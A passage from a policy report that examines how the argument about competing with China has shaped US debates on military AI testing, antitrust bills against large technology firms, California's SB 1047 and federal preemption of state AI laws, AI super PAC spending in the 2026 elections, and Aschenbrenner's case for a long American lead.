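Supporters of speed point first to how slowly the Pentagon normally moves. Schmidt said in 2017 that getting from a specification to a delivered system could take five to 30 years. If the Pentagon waited for proof that China had fielded a dangerous AI weapon, its counter might therefore arrive a decade late. Sherman Kent had defended the missile estimates on similar grounds.

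Time also matters in combat. The commission describes how information about a target usually passes from a sensor through a series of people to the weapon that will fire at it. AI could take over some of those steps. Suppose an enemy missile launcher fires and drives away within ten minutes. A headquarters that needs 15 minutes to find it, identify it and assign a weapon will be too late, but one that needs five can hit it. If both sides have launchers, the faster side may destroy the other's while losing few of its own. The commission expected AI to identify targets both faster and more accurately, and to reduce harm to civilians.

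It is hard to tell how much China can already do with military AI. NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense* says that China and Russia both believe AI and autonomous systems will let them offset America's military advantage, and it cites senior American officers who warned that the United States could lose its technical superiority. Schmidt came back from a 2017 visit to China convinced that its computer scientists would use AI for military as well as commercial purposes.

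These are reasons to take Chinese military AI seriously, but they concern what China wants and what American officials fear, not how many systems China has in service or how well they work. American analysts were in the same position with Soviet missiles in 1960. Better intelligence is worth paying for now, as it was then, because a planner who does not know what the rival has cannot tell which American systems are urgent.

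### Testing and reliability

Many critics of the Pentagon's approach want it to have AI weapons. Kuntz (2025), writing half a year before Hegseth's memorandum, argues in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that America needs them for deterrence and for fighting. But she says the Pentagon has no tools to predict how accurate their algorithms will be, or how well they will work in conditions that differ from those they were trained in. People have used AI mainly in a few fields, and nobody knows well how it will behave in war. Kuntz warns that this uncertainty endangers both military effectiveness and compliance with the laws of war.

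Schmidt said in 2017 that machine learning needs a great many examples, so it does well with traffic, which happens every day, and badly with terrorism, which is rare. War between great powers is even rarer. Hegseth says America has an advantage in its data from two decades of military and intelligence operations, which no other country can match. But most of that fighting was against insurgents who had no navy, air force or satellites. A model trained on this data could be excellent at spotting a truck in a desert but poor at telling a Chinese warship from a ferry in bad weather, and its makers might not find out until a war began.

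An enemy will also try to make the system fail. At the 2017 conference, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson asked whether replacing thousands of soldiers on watch with one vision system would create a single point of failure that someone could hack. Schmidt agreed that a hacked tool would be worse than no tool, and he wanted a human involved in any use of force. He liked Project Maven, an early Pentagon system for intelligence work, partly because it only made recommendations and so could tolerate a mistake. He regarded the remaining problems as straightforward engineering. That may be true, but engineers still have to solve them and test the results.

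Testing takes time, but it can also save time. Suppose a headquarters that needs 15 minutes to deal with a launcher gets a tool that does the job in five. If the officers don't know how often the tool is wrong, they will check its answers by hand, and if that takes ten minutes, they save no time. If they don't check, they may bomb a school bus. The officers can know when to trust the tool, and benefit from its speed, only after someone has measured its errors in conditions close to those of a real battle.

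The technology companies that Hegseth wants to imitate learned this early. A former Google employee at the same conference said that about half of the company's machine-learning teams wrote software to monitor and test the other systems, and that the Pentagon was far behind in this. If that was typical, a department that copies Silicon Valley's pace but treats evaluation as a possible blocker is copying only part of how those companies work.

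The best argument for the 30-day rule is that newer models are often more reliable than the ones they replace, so a department that adopts them slowly may be stuck with worse software. That is probably right for office work, where a month is enough to find out whether a model can draft a letter. In the kill chain, a new model may recognize more targets than the old one but make different mistakes that troops have not learned to expect. The department would need to find those mistakes within the same 30 days, and Kuntz says it lacks the tools to do so.

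## Antitrust: the case for not breaking up American technology companies

Mark Zuckerberg was answering a question about privacy law when he warned in April 2018 that America could "fall behind Chinese competitors". Senator Orrin Hatch had asked which new laws would help after the Cambridge Analytica scandal and which would not. According to the U.S. Senate record of the hearing, Zuckerberg suggested that companies explain simply what they do with data, give people control over it, and get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition. But he said the rules had to leave American firms room to innovate.

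Minutes later he undercut this warning. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether European privacy rules should apply in America, he replied that Facebook would ask users around the world for the consent to face recognition that Europe required, whatever Congress did. If Facebook could do that, a law requiring it to ask Americans would hardly have let China take the lead.

Zuckerberg had also prepared a China argument against breaking up his company in case someone asked, according to Barr's *Facebook's China Argument Revealed in Zuckerberg's Hearing Notes*. A photographer captured his notes, which included the claim that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies". When Senator Dan Sullivan asked whether Facebook was too powerful, Zuckerberg called Chinese internet companies a "real strategic and competitive threat". But when Sullivan asked about regulating or breaking up big companies, Zuckerberg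 said only that Congress should discuss the right regulations, according to a transcript in *Senator Sullivan* (2018), from the senator's office.

### Facebook's own plans for China

China had blocked Facebook since 2009, and Zuckerberg spent years trying to get back in. In November 2016 The New York Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that Facebook had built a tool to keep chosen posts out of users' feeds in particular regions. According to *Facebook Reportedly Built a Censorship Tool For a Possible Return To China* (Kokalitcheva, 2016), a Chinese partner would probably have decided which posts to hide. The tool was one of many experiments and might never have been used. Facebook said it had made no decision about China.

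Sarah Wynn-Williams, a policy director whom Facebook fired in 2017, made more serious accusations before a Senate committee in 2025. She said that executives had briefed China on American AI work to help build an $18 billion business there. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said her testimony was "divorced from reality" (Ortutay, 2025, *Former Facebook exec tells Senate committee company undermined national security with China*). Wynn-Williams had just published a hostile book about the company, and her claim about the AI briefings needs corroboration.

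By July 2020, when a House subcommittee called the heads of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google to testify, Zuckerberg was presenting Facebook as the alternative to China's internet. He may have learned from his failed attempts to enter China how firmly Beijing controls what people see online. He had also lost hope of building a large business there just as Congress was starting to discuss Facebook's size.

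Mark Zuckerberg told the subcommittee in his prepared statement, *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2020), that Facebook invested about $10 billion a year in research and development, but he did not say how much of it went to AI. He also cited PyTorch, a free set of tools that Facebook had developed for building AI systems. PyTorch is a substantial contribution to the field, but developers worldwide use it, so it is weak evidence that Facebook's size gives America an edge over China.

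### What the bills would have required

In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved a package of antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology companies. That October, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Chuck Grassley introduced a Senate version of one of them, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act.

The act would have regulated how the largest platforms treat the businesses that depend on them, without breaking up any company. Amazon, for example, competes with other sellers in its own store. The act would have barred it from unfairly ranking its own batteries above a rival's, or using the rival's private sales data to develop a copy. According to Sykes (2022), in *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (S. 2992)*, an analysis for Congress, a platform could have defended itself by showing that its conduct protected users' privacy, the security of their data or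 the working of its service. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would have enforced the act.

Other bills in the package went further. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act could have forced a company to sell a business that competed with its own platform's users. The Platform Competition and Opportunity Act would have restricted the largest companies' mergers and acquisitions, and the ACCESS Act would have made them open their services to competitors and let users take their data elsewhere. Opponents often attacked the whole package as "breakup bills", but warnings about break-ups do not apply to a rule about how Amazon ranks products.

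### Why size might matter for AI

The companies argue that profits from their existing businesses help them pay for AI research. Computers for training a frontier model cost billions of dollars, and a company with another profitable business can more easily buy them years before the model earns anything. At Google that business is search advertising. A law that cuts Google's profits, or stops it from building AI into products people already use, could leave it with less money for research and less reason to do it. Chinese companies would face no such law and could catch up.

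Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026) gives an example, though it is about innovation more than China. Google puts summaries written by Gemini, its AI model, at the top of search results. The article argues that the act could force Google to limit these summaries or give other companies' AI similar prominence. Competitors would then benefit from the investments of Google, which has spent more than $91 billion on capital projects.

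This drawback is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Google also builds computing capacity to rent to other companies, and a rule about search results would not apply to that business. Reason also objects that the government would not need to prove harm to competition for most of the banned practices. Sykes explains that under the 2022 version, a defendant could defend itself by showing that there was no such harm. That shifts the burden of proof to the company, which matters in court, but it does not make every useful product illegal.

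### The former officials' letter

On September 15, 2021, twelve former national security officials asked House leaders to pause the bills. They included Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, and Dan Coats, a former director of national intelligence. They argued that China was building up "national champion" companies while Congress planned to restrain American ones and leave Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba untouched. They also warned that the bills could "potentially put sensitive U.S. data and IP in the hands of Beijing," according to *Former Intel, Defense Officials* (2021) on the industry blog Project DISCO.

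They asked Congress to study the effects on national security before going further. A long enough study can kill a bill, because a bill that does not pass before a Congress ends has to be reintroduced in the next one.

Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021) reported that several of the signers had joined the boards of organizations that worked for or took money from companies such as Google and Amazon. Politico then reported, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, that all twelve had ties to major technology companies, directly or through organizations the companies funded. Coats worked at the law firm King & Spalding, where he had just helped write a study opposing the bills.

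Competition Policy International's *New Study Says Antitrust Bills Put US Security At Risk* describes an interview Coats gave five days before the letter. He argued that technology companies help the government fight foreign hackers, partly because they are so large, and that Congress had looked at the economics of the bills without considering security. He has a point, since intelligence officials are well placed to know which companies help them. But this supports his argument without addressing the ties, and people don't learn from a career in intelligence whether fairer rankings in Amazon's store would reduce AI research.

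A month later the American Economic Liberties Project (2021), a group that campaigns against monopolies, told the same House leaders that the signers wanted to turn domestic monopolists into "state-supported national champions". The signers had criticized China for supporting such companies, and they had asked only for a delay. Still, if Congress exempted companies from new competition rules because they were useful against China, it would give them a privilege that smaller competitors lacked.

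Other former officials wrote to Republicans, some of whom wanted to break up the platforms because they believed the companies censored conservatives. Robert O'Brien and John Ratcliffe, who had held senior security posts under Trump, were among those who warned that breaking them up could help the Chinese Communist Party, according to Fox Business.

### The American Edge Project

Facebook also helped fund a public campaign by the American Edge Project, an advocacy group founded in December 2019 that called itself a coalition in defense of American innovation. The Washington Post reported the funding in May 2020. The group advertised against the antitrust bills, arguing that they would weaken American technology companies and help China. By 2025 it was campaigning on AI, citing rivalry with China to argue that Congress should override state AI laws.

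One television advertisement used the China argument without explaining the bill it opposed. A personal blog, *Pending in Congress is Bill S 2992* (2022), describes the advertisement, in which a self-described rancher urges viewers to tell their conservative senators to vote against the bill because it will aid China. The blogger, who does not name the sponsor, wondered at first whether it was a farm bill.

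### Does concentration help a country's AI?

Economists have argued for decades about whether large companies or competitive markets produce more innovation. Joseph Schumpeter thought that large companies with some market power could better afford research. Kenneth Arrow answered in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from a new product, because the product replaces profits the monopolist already earns.

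A company earning $10 billion a year from search would gain only $2 billion a year by building an AI assistant that earned $12 billion but destroyed the search business. A newcomer would gain the full $12 billion, so it would have much more reason to build the assistant. But once a newcomer started, the search company would stand to lose its $10 billion and would have to build one too.

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but the company opened a general-purpose chatbot to the public only in 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become popular. Google may have waited for reasons such as worries about wrong answers, but competition clearly hurried it. Still, Google invented the transformer while it dominated search, so the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, goes too far when it says in its reply to the officials'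 letter that monopolies "have no reason to innovate".

OpenAI's success also supports the argument for scale. OpenAI was a young company, but it trained its models with Microsoft's computers and money. Anthropic raised money from Amazon and Google. Some of the large companies' profits thus helped pay for newcomers' models. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would not have banned such investments, but a strict limit on acquisitions could have discouraged some of them, since many investors in young companies hope a bigger company will buy their stake.

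*US-China AI Race* (2023), by the AI Now Institute, a research group that favors stricter regulation of technology companies, notes that the National Security Commission on AI called the consolidation of the AI industry a "threat" to American competitiveness, even though the commission had members from large technology companies. The commission said that a few companies were hiring talent away from start-ups and government, and that the cost of computing was leaving start-ups with fewer ways to grow. It wanted to solve this by combining public and private resources, so its complaint does not amount to support for the antitrust bills. But it does show that people can worry about China and still want less concentration at home.

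President Joe Biden had drawn a similar conclusion in his July 2021 executive order on competition, which stated that the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization" but more competition. David Cicilline, the Democrat who led the House antitrust subcommittee, told Axios that the lack of competition was itself a threat to national security because it had reduced innovation.

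### China restrains its own platforms

In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, said that Americans worried about the power of Chinese technology companies and realized that "these companies are not going to be broken up." But China soon acted against its large technology companies. In 2020 Beijing stopped what would have been a record share sale by Ant Group, the company behind the payments app Alipay. By September 2021 Chinese regulators were trying to break up Alipay, and during the same campaign they fined Alibaba and Tencent. Axios noted that the former officials' letter did not mention any of this.

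Some scholars cited by AI Now think the Chinese government used the campaign to reassert control over private business and push companies to follow its industrial policy, so its aim may not have been to help small companies compete. The campaign may also have reduced investment in China, and an American opponent of the bills could reasonably call it a mistake that the United States should avoid.

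It did not stop China from advancing in AI. DeepSeek, the company behind R1, grew out of a hedge fund, not one of the big platforms. One example does not prove that restraining platforms helps AI, and Alibaba, which is a big platform, has built strong models too. But DeepSeek's success is hard to reconcile with the claim that a country needs to protect its largest platforms to compete.

A similar assumption about China appears in debates on privacy. In 2022, an official at the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a proposed federal privacy law could hurt American companies in the AI race with China. AI Now replies that China has a growing body of data-protection law, though it concedes that these laws do not guarantee meaningful enforcement.

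### What happened to the bill

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the American Innovation and Choice Online Act by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022. It had eight Democratic and six Republican sponsors, according to The Lobby News' *American Innovation and Choice Online Act*. But Schumer, the majority leader, never brought it to the floor, and it expired when that Congress ended.

The China argument may have reduced support for the bill, but there were other reasons to oppose or delay it. Several Democratic senators feared that the bill would make it harder for platforms to remove hate speech and false claims, because a publisher penalized by a platform could use the law to claim discrimination. Senators from California worried that it would hurt companies in their state. Technology companies told consumers that the bill would ruin popular services such as Amazon Prime. Klobuchar and Grassley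 said they had the 60 votes needed to end debate, but Schumer doubted it, and he had other bills to pass before the November elections. Republicans then won the House, and Jim Jordan, who opposed the bill, became chairman of its Judiciary Committee.

Fear of China also didn't stop antitrust cases under existing law. The Justice Department won both of its monopoly cases against Google, and Reason cites them as evidence that the government doesn't need a new law.

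The China argument's influence is clearest in the text of the bill. Klobuchar's revised version denied its protections to businesses that were clear national security risks or controlled by China's government. The 2023 version also excluded any company organized under Chinese law. These changes addressed the fear that American platforms would have to share data with Chinese companies, but not the claim that the law would leave less money for research.

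Grassley and Klobuchar introduced the bill again on June 11, 2026. It now covers platforms with at least $175 billion in annual revenue that reach about a third of Americans. The start-up investor Y Combinator and the software company Replit endorsed it, saying it would keep markets open to small companies. They have an interest too, since Y Combinator's investments could gain from a law that restrains bigger competitors. The sponsors also promise that the bill gives the government no authority to "dictate AI development", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice*.

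## State AI laws: California's SB 1047 and the attempts at a federal ban

While Congress left AI safety to the companies, California tried to regulate it. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The final version, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), passed the Assembly on August 28 and the Senate the next day.

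The bill applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely, according to the bill's summary, reproduced by the AI law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024). AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists yearly audits and a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out computing power for training would also have had duties, and a new state board would have overseen the system.

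Wiener wanted to prevent catastrophes such as a major cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon. He argued that his bill wrote into law safety measures that the leading developers had already promised the White House they would take. If they were keeping those promises, the bill would have added less to their costs than its opponents implied. The promises were voluntary and carried no fines, but under the version of the bill that legislators were debating in early August, the attorney general could seek a fine of 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

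### "Let China take the lead"

The loudest opponent was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the firm paid for stopsb1047.com, a website that claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives.

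On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was the worst time to put new burdens on American ones. The firm said it had invested in nearly 100 companies developing AI, so it knew the business well and had a lot of money at stake. Its only evidence that Chinese companies were catching up was a New York Times article, but the claim was right, as DeepSeek showed when it released R1 less than six months later.

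The firm said much less about how SB 1047 would help China. It warned that California might lose developers to "other states and countries—including China". But the companies it named as having moved or expanded elsewhere, such as Tesla and Apple, had gone to places like Texas and North Carolina. If an AI company moves from San Francisco to Austin, California loses jobs and tax revenue, but the company stays in the United States. A developer that moved to China would have trouble buying the best American chips and would have to answer to Chinese regulators.

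Most of the letter was about issues other than China, which was not among its seven listed objections. The objections included vague wording, costs for start-ups and a rule that developers describe their models' possible harms under penalty of perjury. Some of them were good, and Wiener dropped the perjury rule before the final vote.

The firm also objected that the bill favored companies that keep their models private over those that publish them for anyone to download. This objection could have supported a better argument about China. If Meta had stopped publishing its models for fear of lawsuits over what strangers did with them, start-ups around the world might have built their products on free Chinese models, and China would have gained influence even if the best American models stayed ahead. Wiener's final text dealt with part of this problem by limiting the shutdown rule to copies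 that the developer controlled, but developers could still worry about liability.

Several well-known researchers also opposed the bill, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Meta's Yann LeCun. Fortune (2024) lists China last among opponents' complaints, after legal uncertainty and harm to small companies. Transformer found that every major American AI company was lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was. The same article cites polls in which 77 percent of Californians supported the bill.

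### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His veto message never mentions China (Newsom, 2024). His main objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that a large model would face strict standards even when people used it for something harmless, and he wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence.

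Newsom came closest to the China argument when he warned against curtailing innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he maintained that the state had a role in regulating AI's risks to national security, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

Newsom's veto message contains only the reasons he wanted to publish, and Andreessen Horowitz may well have influenced him in private. The firm had hired one of his closest advisers as a lobbyist, according to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, an article very critical of the firm. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) called the firm's campaign a "winning crusade". But the firm had many arguments, and nothing in the message suggests that the one about China persuaded him.

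### The ten-year moratorium

Companies that had fought one state's bill could avoid many more such fights through preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with exceptions such as laws that made AI easier to deploy. The moratorium would have applied to existing laws as well as new ones, and its sponsors proposed no federal safety rules to replace them.

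Ted Cruz had held his Senate Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, a few days before the text came out. Sam Altman testified that complying with fifty different sets of rules would be very hard for OpenAI and would slow it down. He asked for a single, light-touch federal framework. He thought America was ahead of China, but not by much.

The House passed the bill on May 22 by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it and later admitted she had not known it contained the moratorium, according to *Leading on Common Sense AI Safety*, a statement from a Democratic member of California's Assembly. Meanwhile, supporters of the moratorium made the China argument publicly. The head of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements said "we can't let China get the upper hand," according to Arbel and Tokson.

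On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

Many of the opponents were Republicans who did not object to competing with China. Seventeen Republican governors objected to Washington taking a power away from the states. Forty attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep enforcing laws against harms such as deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people). Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to keep her state's law against copying musicians' voices with AI. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban with exceptions for such laws, but she withdrew her support after deciding the exceptions were too weak.

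A senator could believe every claim about China in the advertisements and still side with Blackburn. Tennessee's law does not slow the training of frontier models, so suspending it would not have helped America stay ahead. The moratorium's sponsors had used a warning about the most powerful AI to justify a ban that also covered state laws on cloned singers' voices and faked photographs. A ban only on state rules for frontier developers would have fitted the argument better.

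The lopsided vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after his deal with Blackburn collapsed, but he did not give up on preemption.

### Fifty rulebooks and the race with China

In November 2025 Donald Trump wrote on social media that America needed one federal standard instead of fifty state regimes, and that otherwise China would easily catch up. He was claiming both that different state rules are expensive to follow and that the expense would make America lose its lead.

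There is decent evidence that the rules are expensive to follow. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. Some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. States may also define AI products differently. Schruers said that small businesses suffer most and that some services may leave the states whose rules are hardest to follow.

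CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them, and the rest don't bind companies.

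Higher legal costs alone do not support the claim about China. Suppose a company in Ohio that sells scheduling software to hospitals has to rewrite its contracts for 20 states. It pays its lawyers more and may sell less. A single federal law could spare it the expense, which is a good reason to want one. But the company does not train frontier models, so its legal bills do not delay the next model from OpenAI or Google. Those companies can afford lawyers far more easily, and few state laws deal with how they build their models.

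Someone who cares more about how widely Americans use AI could reply that the Ohio company matters a great deal. If state rules keep AI out of American hospitals and factories while Chinese hospitals and factories adopt it quickly, America could fall behind economically even with the best models. That is a better version of the argument, but it would need a comparison with China's rules and pace of adoption, which a forecast of American tax revenue cannot provide.

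The complaint about fifty rulebooks is also about their number, which one strict federal law would address as well as one lenient law. The moratorium would have left the country with no rulebook. How much safety rules burden the leading developers, and whether that burden is large enough to affect competition with China, is a separate question with its own evidence.

### The laws that states passed anyway

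A year to the day after his veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require them to hire auditors or to be able to shut a model down.

The China argument does not explain why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, because it had grown stronger in between with DeepSeek's release of R1. His published reasons do not fully explain the change either, because SB 53 also uses computing power to determine which developers it covers. He probably signed SB 53 because it imposed lighter duties and met softer opposition from the industry, with Anthropic endorsing it.

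New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Starting January 1, 2027, it will require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has since passed its own frontier safety law, SB 315. California's SB 813 concerns independent organizations that would verify developers' safety work.

For frontier developers, the patchwork is mainly a few state laws with overlapping duties. California normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours will usually meet both deadlines. Other states may add rules that are harder to reconcile, which is a fair reason for companies to want a federal law soon.

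### From the executive order to the FRONTIER Act

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and he barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. The order did not cancel any state law, but it made keeping one more expensive. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), answered that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

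This pressure may have worked in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Before any court had ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a weaker one, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's politicians were arguing about changes to the act well before the lawsuits, so they might have weakened it anyway.

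The White House also opposed a Utah bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

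In March the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which existing federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to do this.

Meanwhile, some members of Congress had started to offer federal oversight in exchange for limits on state laws. On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of the largest AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The freeze was shorter and much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. States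 could still regulate how people used AI, and their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would stay in force.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court against other state laws. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI" at the debate with Schruers.

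Obernolte and Trahan broke up their draft, and 11 bills from it passed the House Science Committee that summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By mid-September none had reached the House floor. On July 23 the two introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. In return, states could not impose new duties on them for transparency, audits or incident reports. Trahan's office said the bill would in effect make the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois federal.

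In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act will ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI". A year earlier, supporters of the moratorium had given much the same reason for having neither state nor federal rules. Obernolte used it to support a bill containing many of the duties Fiefia had proposed in Utah. Appeals to American leadership can therefore support quite strict rules, as long as they are the same in every state.

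### Leading the Future

Some of the investors who had fought SB 1047 then tried to influence who would write the federal law. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. According to Transformer, the founders said it would support a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

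The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each that year. The investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway also contributed, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), which summarizes several news reports. One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. A nonprofit arm can run advertisements without naming its donors.

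Its representatives did not always talk about China. The strategist Zac Moffatt says the group backs "pro-innovation candidates" who understand the need for a national framework (Fox News, *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*). The group supported one of them, Obernolte, in his June primary (Fox News, *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*).

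The group's first big target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Think Big spent more than $8 million against him, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, even though Public First, a rival group that wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic, had spent $15 million to help him.

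Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates in the November elections, and 41 of them won, with two races still undecided, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The group had spent at least $54 million. Many of the winners were running in safe seats, which makes its success rate less impressive. In South Carolina, it spent more than $4.1 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in a heavily Republican state, and she lost. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, whom American Mission had backed with more than $500,000 each, also lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

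Some of the winners disagreed with the group's donors. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who ended up supporting state AI rules that the donors opposed. After the Bores race, OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman canceled a second gift of $25 million, and Conway said he would not give again.

Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won. One was Scott Wiener, who will enter the House in January, a little over two years after Newsom vetoed his bill, SB 1047.

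Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. Many Democrats had campaigned against technology companies and their data centers, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) treats the result as a warning to politicians who side with the industry. But voters were also angry about other things, including Trump, and nobody asked them to choose between state AI laws and a lead over China.

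The election has already changed the FRONTIER Act. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so the industry would get a federal law and still face different rules in different states. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election. Trahan's version would therefore need at least four Republican votes there, and then Trump's signature.

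## The 2025 AI Action Plan: data centers, power and copyright

In 2025, the companies that fought state AI laws also wanted help from the government. OpenAI asked the White House for loans, faster permits, government contracts and support for training on copyrighted work, citing China as a reason for each request. A former OpenAI employee had set out much of the reasoning in 2024.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead

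In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay arguing that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and lead quickly to superintelligence. In his chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could decide a war. He compares such a lead to the advantage of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which used far better technology to destroy the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a billion automated scientists could create a similar gap within years, and perhaps find ways to disable an enemy's nuclear weapons.

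Aschenbrenner rated the Chinese models of 2024 as equal, at best, to those of second-tier American companies. But he thought China could catch up by building power plants and data centers faster than America and by stealing American companies' methods, because their security was so poor.

He wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and wanted America to plan on the assumption that it would. He did not claim that China's government had already started such an effort. Planning for a rival's likely response is reasonable, as long as nobody later repeats the assumption as a fact.

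If Chinese spies can copy every American advance, faster American research also speeds up China's, and the lead doesn't grow. For this reason, Aschenbrenner made securing the labs his most urgent demand.

He also wanted the lead because it would allow time for safety work, a reason that people who use the China argument often leave out. A country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, can stop for six months to make a dangerous system safe and still be ahead. He calls this being able to "cash in" part of the lead. His argument therefore supports slowing down at the critical moment, and it fails if leaders who have spent years hearing that America can never slow down refuse to do so.

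Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his forecasts. He could profit if investors believed him, though he would also lose money if he was wrong.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

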